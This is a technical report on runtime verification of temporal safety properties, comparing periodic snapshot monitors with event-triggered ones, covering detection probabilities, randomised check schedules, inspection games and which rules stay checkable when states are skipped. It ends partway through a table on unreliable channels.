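# Periodic and event-triggered runtime monitoring of temporal safety properties

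## What a runtime monitor checks and what wakes it

Runtime monitoring, also known as runtime verification, checks a system against a specified property while the system runs. The runtime monitor is the process that reads the execution as it happens and gives a verdict on the property. The system can be a program, a piece of hardware, a sensor network or an AI agent that acts through outside tools, as long as something can observe its behaviour. An event-triggered monitor wakes whenever a relevant event occurs. A periodic monitor, often called "time-triggered" or "sampling-based" in the literature, wakes at fixed intervals, and the length of each interval is the sampling period, T.

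Runtime monitoring is usually contrasted with model checking, which takes a complete model of a system and examines every execution the model allows. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, the source of most of the definitions below, point out that a monitor faces a much easier problem because it only has to decide whether one execution belongs to the set of allowed executions. This requires no model, so monitoring works on black boxes, but the answer covers only that one run.

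Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, trace the community that calls itself "runtime verification" to a workshop in 2001, and they warn that researchers still disagree about whether "verification" and "monitoring" mean the same thing.

Three rules show most of what a monitor may have to cope with:

- A secret file is never publicly readable. This is an invariant, a condition that has to hold at every moment.
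- No deployment happens before approval. This rule is about order. Deploying is fine and approving is fine, but one has to come first.
- The system revokes access within 60 seconds of a task's end. This is a deadline, and nobody can check it without a clock.

### Traces, events and snapshots

A trace is the sequence of states or events that an execution produces. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish two ways to obtain a trace. An observer can inspect the system's current state at particular times, or record its actions and state changes as they happen.

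A snapshot is the system's state as read at one moment, with no record of how it got there. For the secret file, this could be its permission setting at 12:01, for example. An event is a change or action that can alter the verdict, such as a write to a watched variable or a tool call (an AI agent's request to run an outside function). The command that changed the secret file's permissions is an event. An event record is a stored list of all relevant events, which a monitor can read later. Bartocci and colleagues use "event" for any observation, so their events include what this report calls snapshots.

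Each position in a trace lists which of a fixed set of atomic propositions are true at that moment. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a single moment, such as *public* or *deploy*. The trace { }, {approve}, {deploy} records a moment when none of these propositions is true, then an approval, then a deployment. A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable.

### Writing the rules down

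The most common notation for such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬). Three of them matter here:

- Next, X φ: φ holds at the next position.
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds at some position, now or later, and φ holds at every position before that one.
- Always, G φ: φ holds at the current position and at every later one.

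The exact definition of until matters because small differences in it change verdicts. Bauer and colleagues say that φ U ψ holds at position i of an infinite trace if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i and φ holds at every position l with i ≤ l < k. This requires ψ to hold eventually, but φ doesn't have to hold at k. "Eventually" is defined from until (F φ is short for *true* U φ), and "always" is then ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

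The secret-file rule becomes G ¬public, and the deployment rule becomes ¬deploy U approve. LTL cannot express the deadline because it describes the order of positions but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators, so the deadline becomes G (end → F[0,60] revoked), which means that whenever a task ends, a revocation follows within 60 seconds.

*A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools* (Falcone, Krstić and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a rule that depends on time as well as order. The rule allows a program to read a file only within five minutes of opening it. If the program opens the file at minute 0 and reads it at minutes 3 and 6, both reads are in the correct order, but the second breaks the rule because it is a minute late.

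The "next" operator is awkward because its meaning depends on which events someone chose to record. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that should change from green to red. If the trace also includes presses of the pedestrian button, it may run green, button, red. A rule that requires red at the very next position then fails, although the light behaved correctly.

### Bad prefixes and three verdicts

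LTL describes infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite one. It can still detect a violation if that finite trace is a bad prefix, meaning that the property is broken whatever follows. Formally, a finite trace u is a bad prefix for a set L of acceptable traces if uw lies outside L for every infinite continuation w. A good prefix is a finite trace that every infinite continuation keeps inside L.

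A temporal safety property is a rule about behaviour over time for which an observer can recognise every violation after finitely many steps. Formally, every trace outside L begins with a bad prefix. G ¬public is a safety property because any trace that breaks it contains a position where the file is public, and the trace up to and including that position is a bad prefix. Making the file private again ends the exposure, but the prefix stays bad. This matters particularly for periodic monitors, because the current state can stop showing a violation within seconds even though the trace still violates the property. A transient violation is one whose visible condition lasts a limited time d and then disappears.

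The deadline is also a safety property because it has a bound. Once more than 60 seconds have passed since the end of a task without a revocation, no later event can undo the violation. If the rule had no bound and only required revocation *eventually*, no finite trace would violate it, because the revocation might still come.

The formula ¬deploy U approve requires approval to arrive eventually, so an infinite trace with neither approval nor deployment violates it, even though no finite part of that trace is a bad prefix. Strictly speaking, the formula is therefore not a safety property. Bauer and colleagues list the pattern p U q as a co-safety property, meaning that every satisfying trace begins with a good prefix. People who say "no deployment before approval" usually mean the variant with "weak until", which also holds if neither ever happens and is a safety property. A monitor gives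 the same verdicts for both formulas because they have exactly the same good and bad prefixes. They differ only on infinite traces in which neither approval nor deployment happens.

A monitor can now give one of three verdicts on the trace so far:

- violated (⊥), if the trace is a bad prefix;
- satisfied (⊤), if it is a good prefix;
- inconclusive (?), if the future can still decide either way.

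Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts misleads. Before anyone has approved or deployed anything, "satisfied" would be premature and "violated" would be wrong. Both of these verdicts are also final. One of the two postulates for any monitor in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) is that a verdict must rest on a finite prefix and cannot be revoked.

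Aceto and colleagues note that a finite observation can show that a system has violated a safety property, but in general cannot show that the system satisfies one. A monitor for G ¬public that has run for a year without raising an alarm still has the verdict "inconclusive". The lack of an alarm is evidence that no violation occurred only if the monitor would have caught one, which depends on what it observes and when.

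For some rules, the monitor can only ever return the third verdict, inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 usable LTL formulas from a collection of specification patterns that practitioners use. For 43 of them, the monitor was a single inconclusive state that looped back to itself. "Every task's end is eventually followed by a revocation" is a rule of this kind. Adding "within 60 seconds" makes it worth monitoring.

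### A monitor for "no deployment before approval"

Bauer and colleagues show how to turn any LTL formula into a monitor. The construction starts with two automata over infinite traces, one that accepts the traces satisfying the formula and one that accepts those violating it. The next step is to check whether each state has any accepted continuation. A finite trace is a bad prefix if it leaves the first automaton with no way to accept, and a good prefix if it leaves the second with none. Running both automata side by side and merging equivalent states yields the smallest deterministic machine that gives the correct verdict at the earliest position the trace allows.

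Their worked example is a rule for C++ programs: no thread starts before initialisation has finished. With the names changed, it is the deployment rule. The combined machine has four states, and merging leaves three:

- q₀, inconclusive. The machine starts here and stays as long as neither *deploy* nor *approve* occurs.
- q⊥, violated. The machine moves here from q₀ on a position with *deploy* but not *approve*, and never leaves.
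- q⊤, satisfied. The machine moves here from q₀ on a position with *approve*, and never leaves.

Here is a run on a four-step trace in which the approval comes one step too late:

| Step | What happens | Propositions true | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build finishes | { } | q₀ | ? |
| 2 | The tests pass | { } | q₀ | ? |
| 3 | Deployment | {deploy} | q⊥ | ⊥ |
| 4 | Approval | {approve} | q⊥ | ⊥ |

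The monitor reaches its verdict at step 3, the earliest possible point, and the approval at step 4 doesn't change it. Swapping the last two steps changes the verdicts to ?, ?, ⊤, ⊤.

The machine keeps no copy of the trace. It records the past only through its current state, which is one of three. In the worst case, the size of such a machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for the patterns in the same collection that can reach a verdict, Bauer and colleagues found about as many states as the formula has symbols. Feeding the machine every position of the trace, in order, is usually harder than evaluating the logic.

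### What the monitor observes and when it evaluates

The legal and illegal four-step traces both end with the software live and approved. An observer who sees only that final state cannot tell them apart, but one who reads a complete log can, even long afterward, so lateness alone is not the problem. "Periodic monitoring" can mean either checking the current state every minute or reading through a log every minute.

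What a monitor observes, snapshots or a full event record, is a separate choice from when it evaluates the rule, at each event or on a schedule. Together, the two choices give four combinations. Falcone and colleagues, whose taxonomy covers 60 monitoring tools, likewise distinguish whether a trace contains states or events, whether events or a clock trigger the collection of observations, and whether the monitor runs during the execution or after it.

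| | Evaluates at each event | Evaluates on a schedule, every T |
|---|---|---|
| Observes snapshots | Reads the current state after each event. Sees the result of every change, provided the read finishes before the next change. | Reads the current state at each run. Loses whatever began and ended between two runs. |
| Observes a full event record | Processes each entry as it arrives. Skips nothing and can give the verdict at once. | Processes all entries since the last run. Skips nothing, but the verdict comes up to T late. |

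Suppose T is one minute and the monitor runs on the minute. Someone makes the secret file public at 12:00:10 and private again at 12:00:25. The snapshots at 12:00 and 12:01 both show a private file, so a monitor that checks only these snapshots misses the violation. A monitor that reads the event record at 12:01 finds both changes and reports the violation 50 seconds after it began. An event-triggered monitor reports it at 12:00:10.

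The monitor can make a worse mistake with the deployment rule by reporting "satisfied" when the rule was violated. Suppose the deployment happens at 12:00:20 and the approval at 12:00:40, and the snapshot reads two status flags, *deployed* and *approved*. Neither flag is set at 12:00, and both are set at 12:01. If the monitor feeds them to the machine above as a single position, the machine goes to q⊤, because until does not require ¬deploy at the position where *approve* holds. Verdicts are final, so the monitor does not correct the error.

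Suppose a task ends at 12:00:05 and the system revokes access at 12:01:20, 15 seconds after the one-minute deadline. From snapshots taken every minute, a monitor can tell only that the task ended between 12:00 and 12:01 and that the revocation happened between 12:01 and 12:02, so the gap could be anything from almost nothing to almost two minutes. If an event record includes timestamps, the monitor can subtract them to get the exact gap of 75 seconds.

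Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister (2013), in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, addressed the same problem in C programs. Their periodic monitor interrupts the program at a fixed frequency and reads the variables that the rule mentions. If a variable changes more than once between two readings, the monitor gets only the last value. One of their remedies is to store a history. They insert an instruction next to an instruction that changes a watched variable, to copy the new value into spare memory. The monitor reads that memory along with the current state when it wakes, so it can sleep longer without missing a change that matters to the rule. This in effect moves a monitor from the top right of the table towards the bottom right. It also shows that the line between a snapshot and a record is not sharp, since a state that includes its own history is a record.

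Some monitors rely on snapshots alone, mostly because keeping a complete record takes work. A monitor that reads the record on a schedule avoids evaluating the property at every event, but something still has to record every event. Some systems have no place to attach a recorder and can expose only their current state. A record can also have gaps, because an event that nobody thought to log is missing however often the monitor reads the record. Bartocci and colleagues add that in distributed systems the recorder may only be able to establish a partial order of events. If the deployment and the approval happen on different machines and the record does not show which came first, the monitor cannot decide whether the ordering rule was followed, even if the log has no gaps.

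An event-triggered monitor does not always process an event as soon as it occurs. In what Bartocci and colleagues call synchronous monitoring, the system stops after every event and waits until the monitor has processed it. In asynchronous monitoring the system keeps running, which usually slows it less, but the monitor may report a violation late. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) notes that a monitor working alongside a live system must analyse events quickly enough that they do not pile up and overflow the memory. An event-triggered monitor that copes with light traffic can therefore fail under heavy traffic.

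Offline monitoring is the other extreme, where the monitor receives the whole log after the system has finished. This is the bottom-right cell of the table with T equal to the length of the run. It checks everything in the log, which may be enough for an audit, but it cannot stop a deployment or close a file while the file is still exposed. The harm from a late verdict depends on the rule and on what somebody could have done with an earlier one.

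A monitor that takes periodic snapshots cannot rely on a later run to catch a transient violation, because the evidence may be gone by then. Whether it catches a violation depends on how long the violation stays visible, d, relative to the sampling period T.

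## How likely a scheduled check is to miss a short violation

Suppose a periodic monitor takes a snapshot every T seconds and a violation stays visible for d seconds. Assume that the snapshot takes no time, that the monitor recognises any violation the snapshot contains, and that the violation is equally likely to start at any moment between two snapshots. If d is shorter than T, the monitor catches the violation only when it starts in the last d seconds before a snapshot. Those seconds make up a share d/T of the interval, so d/T is the chance of detection. If d is at least T, a snapshot always falls inside the violation. In one formula:

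chance of detection = min(1, d/T)

If the secret file is public for 3 seconds and the monitor checks every 60 seconds, the chance is 3/60, or 5 percent.

The monitor is more likely to catch a violation at least once if it recurs. If the file becomes public 20 times, each time at an independent random moment, the probability of missing all 20 exposures is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the monitor has a 64 percent chance of catching at least one. That chance reaches 95 percent at 59 exposures. One catch may be enough if it leads somebody to the cause, but coverage (the share of real violations that the monitor reports) still averages 5 percent.

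When durations vary, putting the average duration into the formula can overstate coverage. Suppose half of all exposures last 1 second and half last 119 seconds. The average is 60 seconds, so with T = 60 the formula gives a detection probability of 1, but the monitor catches all the long exposures and only one in 60 of the short ones, or about 51 percent overall. Lin (2019), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, analysed the mathematically equivalent problem of guards passing a point where an intruder needs a certain time to get in. For cases with several possible durations, Lin recommends calculating the guaranteed detection probability from the shortest.

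Lin also allows for guards who sometimes overlook a violation. If each check recognises a visible violation only with probability p, the chance of detecting one that lasts for a time d, shorter than the sampling period T, falls to p·d/T. A longer violation can span several checks. With p = 0.8 and a violation that lasts exactly two sampling periods, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent.

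Snapshots that miss most exposures can still give a good estimate of total exposure time. Twenty exposures of 3 seconds in a day add up to 60 seconds, or 1/1,440 of the day. A monitor that checks every minute takes 1,440 snapshots a day, and on average one of them shows a public file, so the expected share of snapshots equals the share of the day for which the file was public. One day's estimate is very noisy, but over many days the estimate converges on the correct share, even though the monitor misses 95 percent of the exposures.

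### How long detection takes

A reliable check always detects a violation that persists, but with a delay. If checks run at interval T, the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, so it averages T/2 and never exceeds T. For a check every minute, the average is 30 seconds and the maximum is 60. If each check detects the violation only with probability p, the delay has no upper limit, because each failed check adds another T. The average delay is then T(1/p − 1/2), which is 90 seconds for one-minute checks with p = 0.5.

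In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study of nuclear safeguards for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) calculate the expected detection time from the number of inspections per year and the probability that an inspection misses an illegal activity. An authority can then meet a target detection time with a few thorough inspections or many superficial ones.

They also distinguish between an inspector who wants to detect a violation as early as possible and one who only needs to detect it within some critical time. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models the first case with a loss that grows in proportion to the delay, so the average delay matters. With a critical time of c seconds, the chance that a check occurs within c seconds matters instead. For a persistent violation and reliable checks, this chance is min(1, c/T), the same formula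 as before with c in place of d. If a public file does no harm until somebody has had 10 seconds to copy it, a check every minute prevents the harm one time in six, even if the file would otherwise stay public for a week.

Delay statistics from a running monitor can be misleading if many violations are transient, because they include only the violations the monitor catches. When it catches a 3-second exposure, it does so within 3 seconds, and after 1.5 seconds on average. Its log would show only these short delays, even though it missed 19 out of 20 exposures.

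### Violations that recur in step with the schedule

The formula holds only if the violation starts at a random time relative to the checks. This is often false in software, because scheduled jobs and checks run off the same clock.

Suppose a job runs every minute and leaves the file public from second 10 to second 13. A monitor that checks on the full minute always misses it. If the file is instead public from second 58 to second 1 of the next minute, the monitor detects it every time. The 5 percent is now only the chance that an unknown offset makes the exposure overlap a check. Twenty exposures therefore have a 5 percent chance of all being detected and a 95 percent chance of all being missed, rather than a 64 percent chance of at least one detection.

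The periods don't have to be equal. A job that runs every 90 seconds alternates between two offsets from a 60-second schedule, so the monitor catches either every second exposure or none. A job that runs every 61 seconds starts one second later in the minute each time. Over 60 runs it starts once at each offset, and the monitor catches three exposures, the 5 percent that the formula predicts.

Paxson (1998) warns of this problem in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, a reference document for internet measurement, and adds that the measurements themselves can cause it. If each check disturbs the system slightly, repeating the checks at regular intervals can synchronize the system with them.

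It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. *Poisson versus Periodic Path Probing or Does PASTA Matter* compares measurements taken at regular and at random times between 23 hosts on a research network. In almost all sessions, the two methods' estimates of delay, packet loss and packet spacing did not differ significantly. This is reassuring for averages over a network that carries traffic from many independent sources, but much less so for a monitor and a maintenance job that both start exactly on the minute on the same computer.

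### Checks at random times

The standard way to keep checks from synchronizing with periodic behavior is to check at random times with the same average rate. In Poisson sampling, the waiting times between checks are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean T. Paxson's method is to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and wait −T·ln U seconds. For T = 60 and U = 0.5, the wait is about 42 seconds.

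The number of checks that fall within a violation of length d then has a Poisson distribution with mean d/T. The probability that no check falls within it is e^(−d/T), so the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−d/T). For an average of one check a minute:

| Violation lasts | Fixed schedule, random start | Poisson schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5% | 4.9% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 39% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 63% |
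| 120 seconds | 100% | 86% |
| 180 seconds | 100% | 95% |

The fixed schedule never does worse than Poisson sampling in this table. Lin explains that both schedules place the same average number of checks within a violation, but detecting the same violation twice has no benefit, so it is best to spread the checks as evenly as possible. Poisson sampling puts several checks into some violations and none into others. The difference almost vanishes for very short violations because two checks rarely fall within the same 3 seconds.

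Poisson checks increase detection delay more than they increase the chance of missing a short violation. If checks are T apart on average, a persistent violation waits T on average for the next Poisson check, twice as long as under a fixed schedule, and about one violation in 20 waits longer than 3T. Paxson suggests that people who cannot accept long gaps draw the waiting times uniformly from a range with an upper limit. However, the next check becomes easy to predict as the wait approaches that limit.

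Poisson sampling is better when violations recur in step with a clock. Each 3-second violation has an independent 4.9 percent chance of detection, wherever in the minute it falls. Over 20 violations, the chance of catching at least one is 63 percent, compared with 5 percent for a fixed schedule with an unknown offset.

A compromise is to check once at a random moment in every minute. A 3-second exposure then has a 4.9 to 5 percent chance of being caught, recurring exposures get separate chances, and consecutive checks are always less than two minutes apart. This looks like the best default of the three for a system that doesn't react to the monitor.

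Network researchers often preferred Poisson sampling for another reason, a theorem called "Poisson arrivals see time averages" (PASTA). It means that the share of Poisson checks that find a system in some state matches, on average, the share of time the system spends in that state. Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement*, argue that people have made too much of this. In their simulations, regular checks with a random starting point estimated average delays just as accurately, provided that the checks put no load on the system. When the traffic was correlated over time, the Poisson estimates didn't have the smallest variance. When checks did add load, Poisson sampling was the only schedule they tried that stayed unbiased. So a fixed schedule with a random start is usually fine for estimating how much of the day a file was public, if each check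 is a quick read of the file's permissions.

### When the monitored party reacts to the schedule

All these formulas change if the party that causes the violation knows when the checks happen. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model this situation: an inspector with limited resources chooses when to look, and the inspected party chooses when to break the rule, each taking the other's options into account. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and lists auditing and environmental surveillance among its later applications.

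An inspector usually does best by choosing inspection times at random. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who can inspect only once in n periods. The best strategy is to give each of the first n − 1 periods the same probability of inspection, and the last period a somewhat higher one if a violator who is caught incurs an additional penalty.

As Lin's guards show, a party that can observe checks made at fixed intervals of T can start a violation right after one of them. If the violation lasts less than T, the monitor then has no chance of detecting it. For a violation of length d = 3 and an interval of T = 60, this reduces the chance of detection from 5 percent to zero. With Poisson checks, past check times don't help the observer predict future ones, so the chance stays at 4.9 percent.

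Lin found a schedule that restores the full 5 percent. For a 3-second violation it works like this:

1. Mark a possible check time every 3 seconds.
2. At each mark, check with probability 1/20, independently of everything before. This averages one check a minute.
3. A 3-second violation always covers exactly one mark, whenever it starts, so the monitor catches it with probability 1/20.

Lin proves that no schedule with the same average rate can guarantee more than this 5 percent chance of detection. Hiding the checks from the party doesn't raise the guarantee, but it allows a fixed schedule with a secret random start, which achieves the same 5 percent and is simpler to run. When d ≥ T and each check is reliable, neither randomness nor secrecy is necessary, because a fixed schedule catches the violation even if everyone knows the schedule.

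A weakness of the marked schedule is that somebody has to know d. A party that needs only 1 second and has worked out where the marks are can act between two of them and avoid every check. Lin's advice to plan for the shortest duration applies here too. With a mark every second and a 1/60 probability of a check at each, a 1-second violation has a 1.7 percent chance of detection and a 3-second violation still has a 4.9 percent chance. As the assumed duration shrinks towards zero, the schedule approaches Poisson sampling, which is the natural choice when a monitor's designers cannot say how short a violation might be.

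A fixed budget can also make the schedule easier to predict. If the monitor runs exactly 40 checks a day, a party that has counted 40 knows that there will be no more that day. Lin shows that this advantage becomes small when the planning period is much longer than the party can wait and watch.

### Snapshots and continuous observation compared

*Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) reports a comparison of the two kinds of monitor on the same machine. The comparison comes from work on Vigilare, a hardware monitor first published in 2012 that protects the kernel, the core of an operating system. The property being checked is a simple invariant that some regions of kernel memory never change while the system runs.

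Vigilare is event-triggered. A hardware component called Snooper is attached to the bus, the connection through which the processor reaches the main memory. Snooper monitors all bus traffic and keeps only writes to the protected regions. A small separate computer then analyses these writes. Because it has its own processor and memory, an intruder who controls the main system does not automatically control the monitor.

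For the comparison, Moon and his co-workers replaced Snooper with a component that copies the protected regions at fixed intervals. This periodic version, SnapMon, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each copy and compares it with the hash of the unmodified original. Hashing in software took about 5 seconds per snapshot, far too slow for the test, so they added a hardware accelerator that reduced the time to about 1.3 milliseconds.

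They then generated 500 violations, each of which changed a protected region and restored it after a set time between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The event-triggered monitor caught all of them. SnapMon's results depended on its sampling period, and they fit the formula well:

- With a snapshot every second, it caught about half of the violations that lasted 500 milliseconds. The formula gives 50 percent.
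- With the same period, it caught at most 5 percent of those shorter than 50 milliseconds, where the formula gives less than 5 percent.
- With a snapshot every 50 milliseconds, it caught every violation that lasted longer than 50 milliseconds, as it should when d > T.

SnapMon slowed the system more when it checked more often. On a benchmark that measures how fast programs move data in and out of memory, the average slowdown was 17.5 percent with a 50-millisecond period and 0.5 percent with periods above one second. The worst slowdown with the 50-millisecond period was about 40 percent. The event-triggered monitor caused no discernible slowdown, because it had dedicated hardware and only copied signals that were already on the bus.

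As long as T stays longer than d, halving it doubles both the coverage and the number of snapshots. Once T is as short as the shortest violation, more frequent snapshots only reduce the detection delay. For some programs, engineers can work out from the code how short T has to be.

The test favoured continuous observation in some ways. The violations were artificial, and they all changed memory that Snooper was watching. Moon acknowledges that the bus monitor can miss a change that stays in the processor's cache and never travels over the bus. SnapMon's overhead depends on how much memory it copies, which was only about 1 megabyte on this small embedded system, so frequent snapshots of a larger kernel would add even more overhead. Moon also considered random snapshot times but thought them inadequate, since a short violation can still fall between snapshots. The formula for Poisson sampling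 supports this view, because randomness prevents a party from timing its actions around the snapshots but cannot raise the coverage of short violations above d/T.

### Latches, counters and logs

Coverage also improves if the evidence lasts longer than the violation. The simplest way to achieve this is with a latch, a single bit that switches on when a condition becomes true and stays on until the monitor resets it. Suppose the operating system switches on a latch whenever somebody makes the secret file public. If the file is public from 12:00:10 to 12:00:13, the snapshot at 12:01:00 shows that the file is private but the latch is on. The latch stays on until the next check however short the exposure was, so the chance of detection rises from 5 percent to 100 percent. The delay is the same as for a persistent violation, T/2 on average and T at most.

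If a counter goes up by one at each exposure, the monitor can subtract the previous reading from the current one to find how many exposures occurred between checks, which it cannot do with a latch. The monitor also never has to reset the counter. It does have to reset a latch, and it must read and reset it in a single operation, because an exposure between two separate steps would be lost. A counter does not record when each exposure happened or how long it lasted, so the system needs a log with timestamps for that.

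Some systems already keep traces of changes between checks for other reasons. Unix-like systems, for example, store the time at which a file's permissions or other attributes last changed. A monitor that reads this timestamp along with the permissions can detect that something changed at, say, 12:00:13, but not that the file was public before then.

A latch, like a full event record, requires some part of the monitored system to react at the moment of the event, but it reduces that work to a single write.

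Logs can also overflow. A later version of the Vigilare hardware holds suspicious writes in a buffer until the analysing computer fetches them. Moon notes that writes come in bursts, which makes the right buffer size hard to estimate, and that discarding entries when the buffer is full could lose the critical write. He therefore filtered more strictly before storage, so that the buffer receives only writes to watched addresses whose values are not on a list of harmless ones. A latch or a counter has a fixed size and needs no such buffer, but it does not record the order of events, so it does not solve the problem that snapshots have with the deployment rule.

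## Which rules can still be judged when states are skipped

For the secret file, skipping a state can only hide a violation, because if a snapshot shows the file as public, it was public at that moment. For a rule about order, skipping a state can also make the monitor report a violation that never happened, or declare the rule satisfied after somebody has broken it.

The snapshots of a periodic monitor form an altered copy of the real trace. The copy omits any state that begins and ends between two snapshots and repeats any state that lasts through several, but it keeps the states in order. Missing states cause most of the problems, so we assume for now that the copy contains no repetitions.

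An invariant such as G ¬public applies to each state separately. Any state that breaks it in the monitor's copy of the trace also occurs in the real trace, so every alarm is real. The monitor still misses violations in skipped states, but it never reports that the invariant is satisfied, so it cannot do so wrongly.

### Two wrong verdicts on one rule

Take "no deployment before approval" and suppose that *approve* and *deploy* are each true only at the moment when somebody approves or deploys. The monitor skips one state:

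| Real trace | Correct verdict | Trace the monitor sees | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| { }, {approve}, {deploy} | satisfied | { }, {deploy} | violated |
| { }, {deploy}, {approve} | violated | { }, {approve} | satisfied |

In the first row, the monitor accuses a team that followed the rule. In the second, it clears a team that broke the rule.

Every rule that can lead to both final verdicts has this weakness. Let g be a good prefix of such a rule and b a bad prefix, such as {approve} and {deploy} in the table. The trace b followed by g violates the rule, but a monitor that skips b observes only g and reports "satisfied". The trace g followed by b satisfies the rule, but a monitor that skips g observes only b and raises an alarm. A monitor that can skip any state can therefore give reliable alarms or reliable all-clears for such a rule, but not both.

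This argument assumes that the system can produce any sequence of states. Lasting flags rule some sequences out. Suppose that approval and deployment each switch on a flag that stays on, and consider the first snapshot that shows either flag:

- If only *deployed* is on, the deployment came first. The violation is certain.
- If only *approved* is on, the approval came first, and the monitor can safely report "satisfied".
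- If both are on, the order is unknown, and the monitor should report "inconclusive" instead of the ordinary machine's "satisfied".

Flags therefore remove the false alarm, and this small change to the monitor removes the false all-clear.

### When every alarm is real

A rule is *closed under dropping states* if deleting finitely many states from an acceptable trace always leaves an acceptable trace. For a safety property, skipped states never cause a false alarm exactly when the rule is closed under dropping states. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) prove a theorem of this kind in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*. They call such rules "permissive" and define them by the contrapositive, that inserting states into a violating trace never makes it acceptable.

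If a rule is closed under deleting states, every alarm raised on a shortened trace is real. Suppose the real trace so far is r, and the monitor raises an alarm because the shortened copy it observes, s, is a bad prefix. If the alarm were false, r would have some continuation w that makes rw acceptable. Deleting the skipped states from rw gives sw, which would also be acceptable because the rule is closed. But a bad prefix has no acceptable continuation, so the alarm must be real.

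Closure is also necessary. If a rule is not closed, some acceptable trace t becomes unacceptable when finitely many states are deleted. Because the rule is a safety property, the shortened trace begins with a bad prefix. Every extension of a bad prefix along this trace is also bad, so we can choose one that reaches past the last deletion. A monitor that skips exactly the deleted states therefore raises a false alarm during t.

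Only this second half requires the rule to be a safety property. The rule "approval happens eventually" is not closed under dropping states, since the dropped state may be the one with the approval. It still causes no false alarms, because no finite trace violates it. Kauffman and colleagues state their theorem without restricting it to safety properties, so the theorem fails for rules like this one.

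Three more rules show how to use the condition:

- **Nobody accesses the data after revocation.** A violation is a revocation with an access somewhere later. Deleting states cannot create such a pair where none existed, so the rule is closed and every alarm is real. This is a rule about order, so invariants are not the only rules with reliable alarms. The monitor needs to see both the revocation and one later access, however, which makes a miss more likely than for an invariant.
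- **There is at most one deployment.** Deleting states can only lower the number of deployments, so this rule is closed too.
- **Approvals and deployments alternate, starting with an approval.** Here each approval covers exactly one deployment. The trace approve, deploy, approve, deploy is acceptable. Without its second state it begins with two approvals in a row, which breaks the rule. The rule is not closed, and a skipped deployment can cause a false alarm.

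Closed rules forbid a state, a sequence of states or a certain number of states, all of which a monitor can observe directly. Rules that are not closed require something else to have happened first or in between, and a monitor that skips states can miss it and treat it as not having happened.

### Repeated states and the "next" operator

If a slow deployment lasts through two snapshots, a monitor that counts snapshots showing *deploy* will report two deployments instead of one. The rule "at most one deployment" is closed under dropping states, but counting the same deployment twice still causes a false alarm.

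A property is *stutter-invariant* if repeating a state, or removing such a repetition, never changes whether a trace is acceptable. "No deployment before approval" is stutter-invariant, since reading the same approval twice doesn't change whether it came before deployment. Every LTL formula without the "next" operator is also stutter-invariant, because "until" depends on which states occur and in what order, and repetition changes neither.

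If a safety property is both closed under dropping states and stutter-invariant, all of a snapshot monitor's alarms are real. "At most one deployment" meets the first condition but is sensitive to repetition, which Kauffman and colleagues describe that condition as ruling out, so it is worth checking both.

To fix the counting rule, the monitor can merge identical consecutive snapshots into one. The result is the real trace with some states missing and none repeated, so closure is again enough. However, two separate deployments look like one if the monitor skips everything between them.

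Merging does not rescue rules that depend on "next". Consider G (end → X revoked), which requires the state directly after a task's end to show that the system has revoked access. Sampling can mislead the monitor in three ways:

- The real trace is end, revoked, but *end* lasts through two snapshots. The monitor sees end, end, revoked and raises a false alarm.
- The real trace is end, revoked, idle, and the monitor skips the second state. It sees end, idle and again raises a false alarm.
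- The real trace is end, idle, revoked, and the monitor skips the idle state. It sees end, revoked and misses a violation.

Two consecutive snapshots may not show two consecutive states, so a rule that uses "next" to relate adjacent states depends on information that sampling removes. The rule's writer can often avoid this problem by replacing "next" with a more precise condition. Usually "next" means "soon", which needs a deadline, or "before anything else important", which "until" can express.

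A formula that contains "next" is not always sensitive to repetition. Kauffman and colleagues give the example "infinitely often, p is true and q is true at the next position". A finite number of repetitions cannot change whether a trace satisfies this formula, though no monitor could ever reach a final verdict on it. Sensitivity depends on which traces a formula accepts, and the absence of "next" is only a quick way to confirm that a formula is insensitive to repetition.

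If T is short enough for every state to appear in at least one snapshot, the copy differs from the real trace only by repetitions. The monitor then reaches the correct verdict on any stutter-invariant rule, whether or not the rule is closed.

### Unreliable channels

Event-triggered monitors can also receive damaged traces. Kauffman and colleagues mention the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data reach Earth out of order, with some low-priority messages arriving days late. Even a dedicated debugging connection on a chip has limited capacity and may lose data during a burst of events. In a 2021 article that extends a 2019 conference paper, Kauffman and colleagues examine which verdicts a monitor can rely on in such conditions.

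They model an unreliable channel as a set of *trace mutations*, each a small change to a finite trace. The four kinds are loss, repetition ("stutter"), reordering and corruption. The monitor has information about which kinds the channel can cause, but not about whether or where a mutation has occurred.

A rule is *immune* to a mutation if the mutation never changes the monitor's verdict. This requirement is so strict that no rule worth monitoring is immune to loss, because the channel could lose the whole trace and leave the monitor at "inconclusive". Kauffman and colleagues therefore add a weaker notion, the *trustworthy verdict*. A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the damaged trace, it would also have reached it on the original. For "approval happens eventually", the verdict "satisfied" is trustworthy under loss, because losing states cannot add an approval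 to the trace, but "inconclusive" is not, because the approval may be among the lost states.

| Mutation | Effect on the trace | Trustworthy verdicts |
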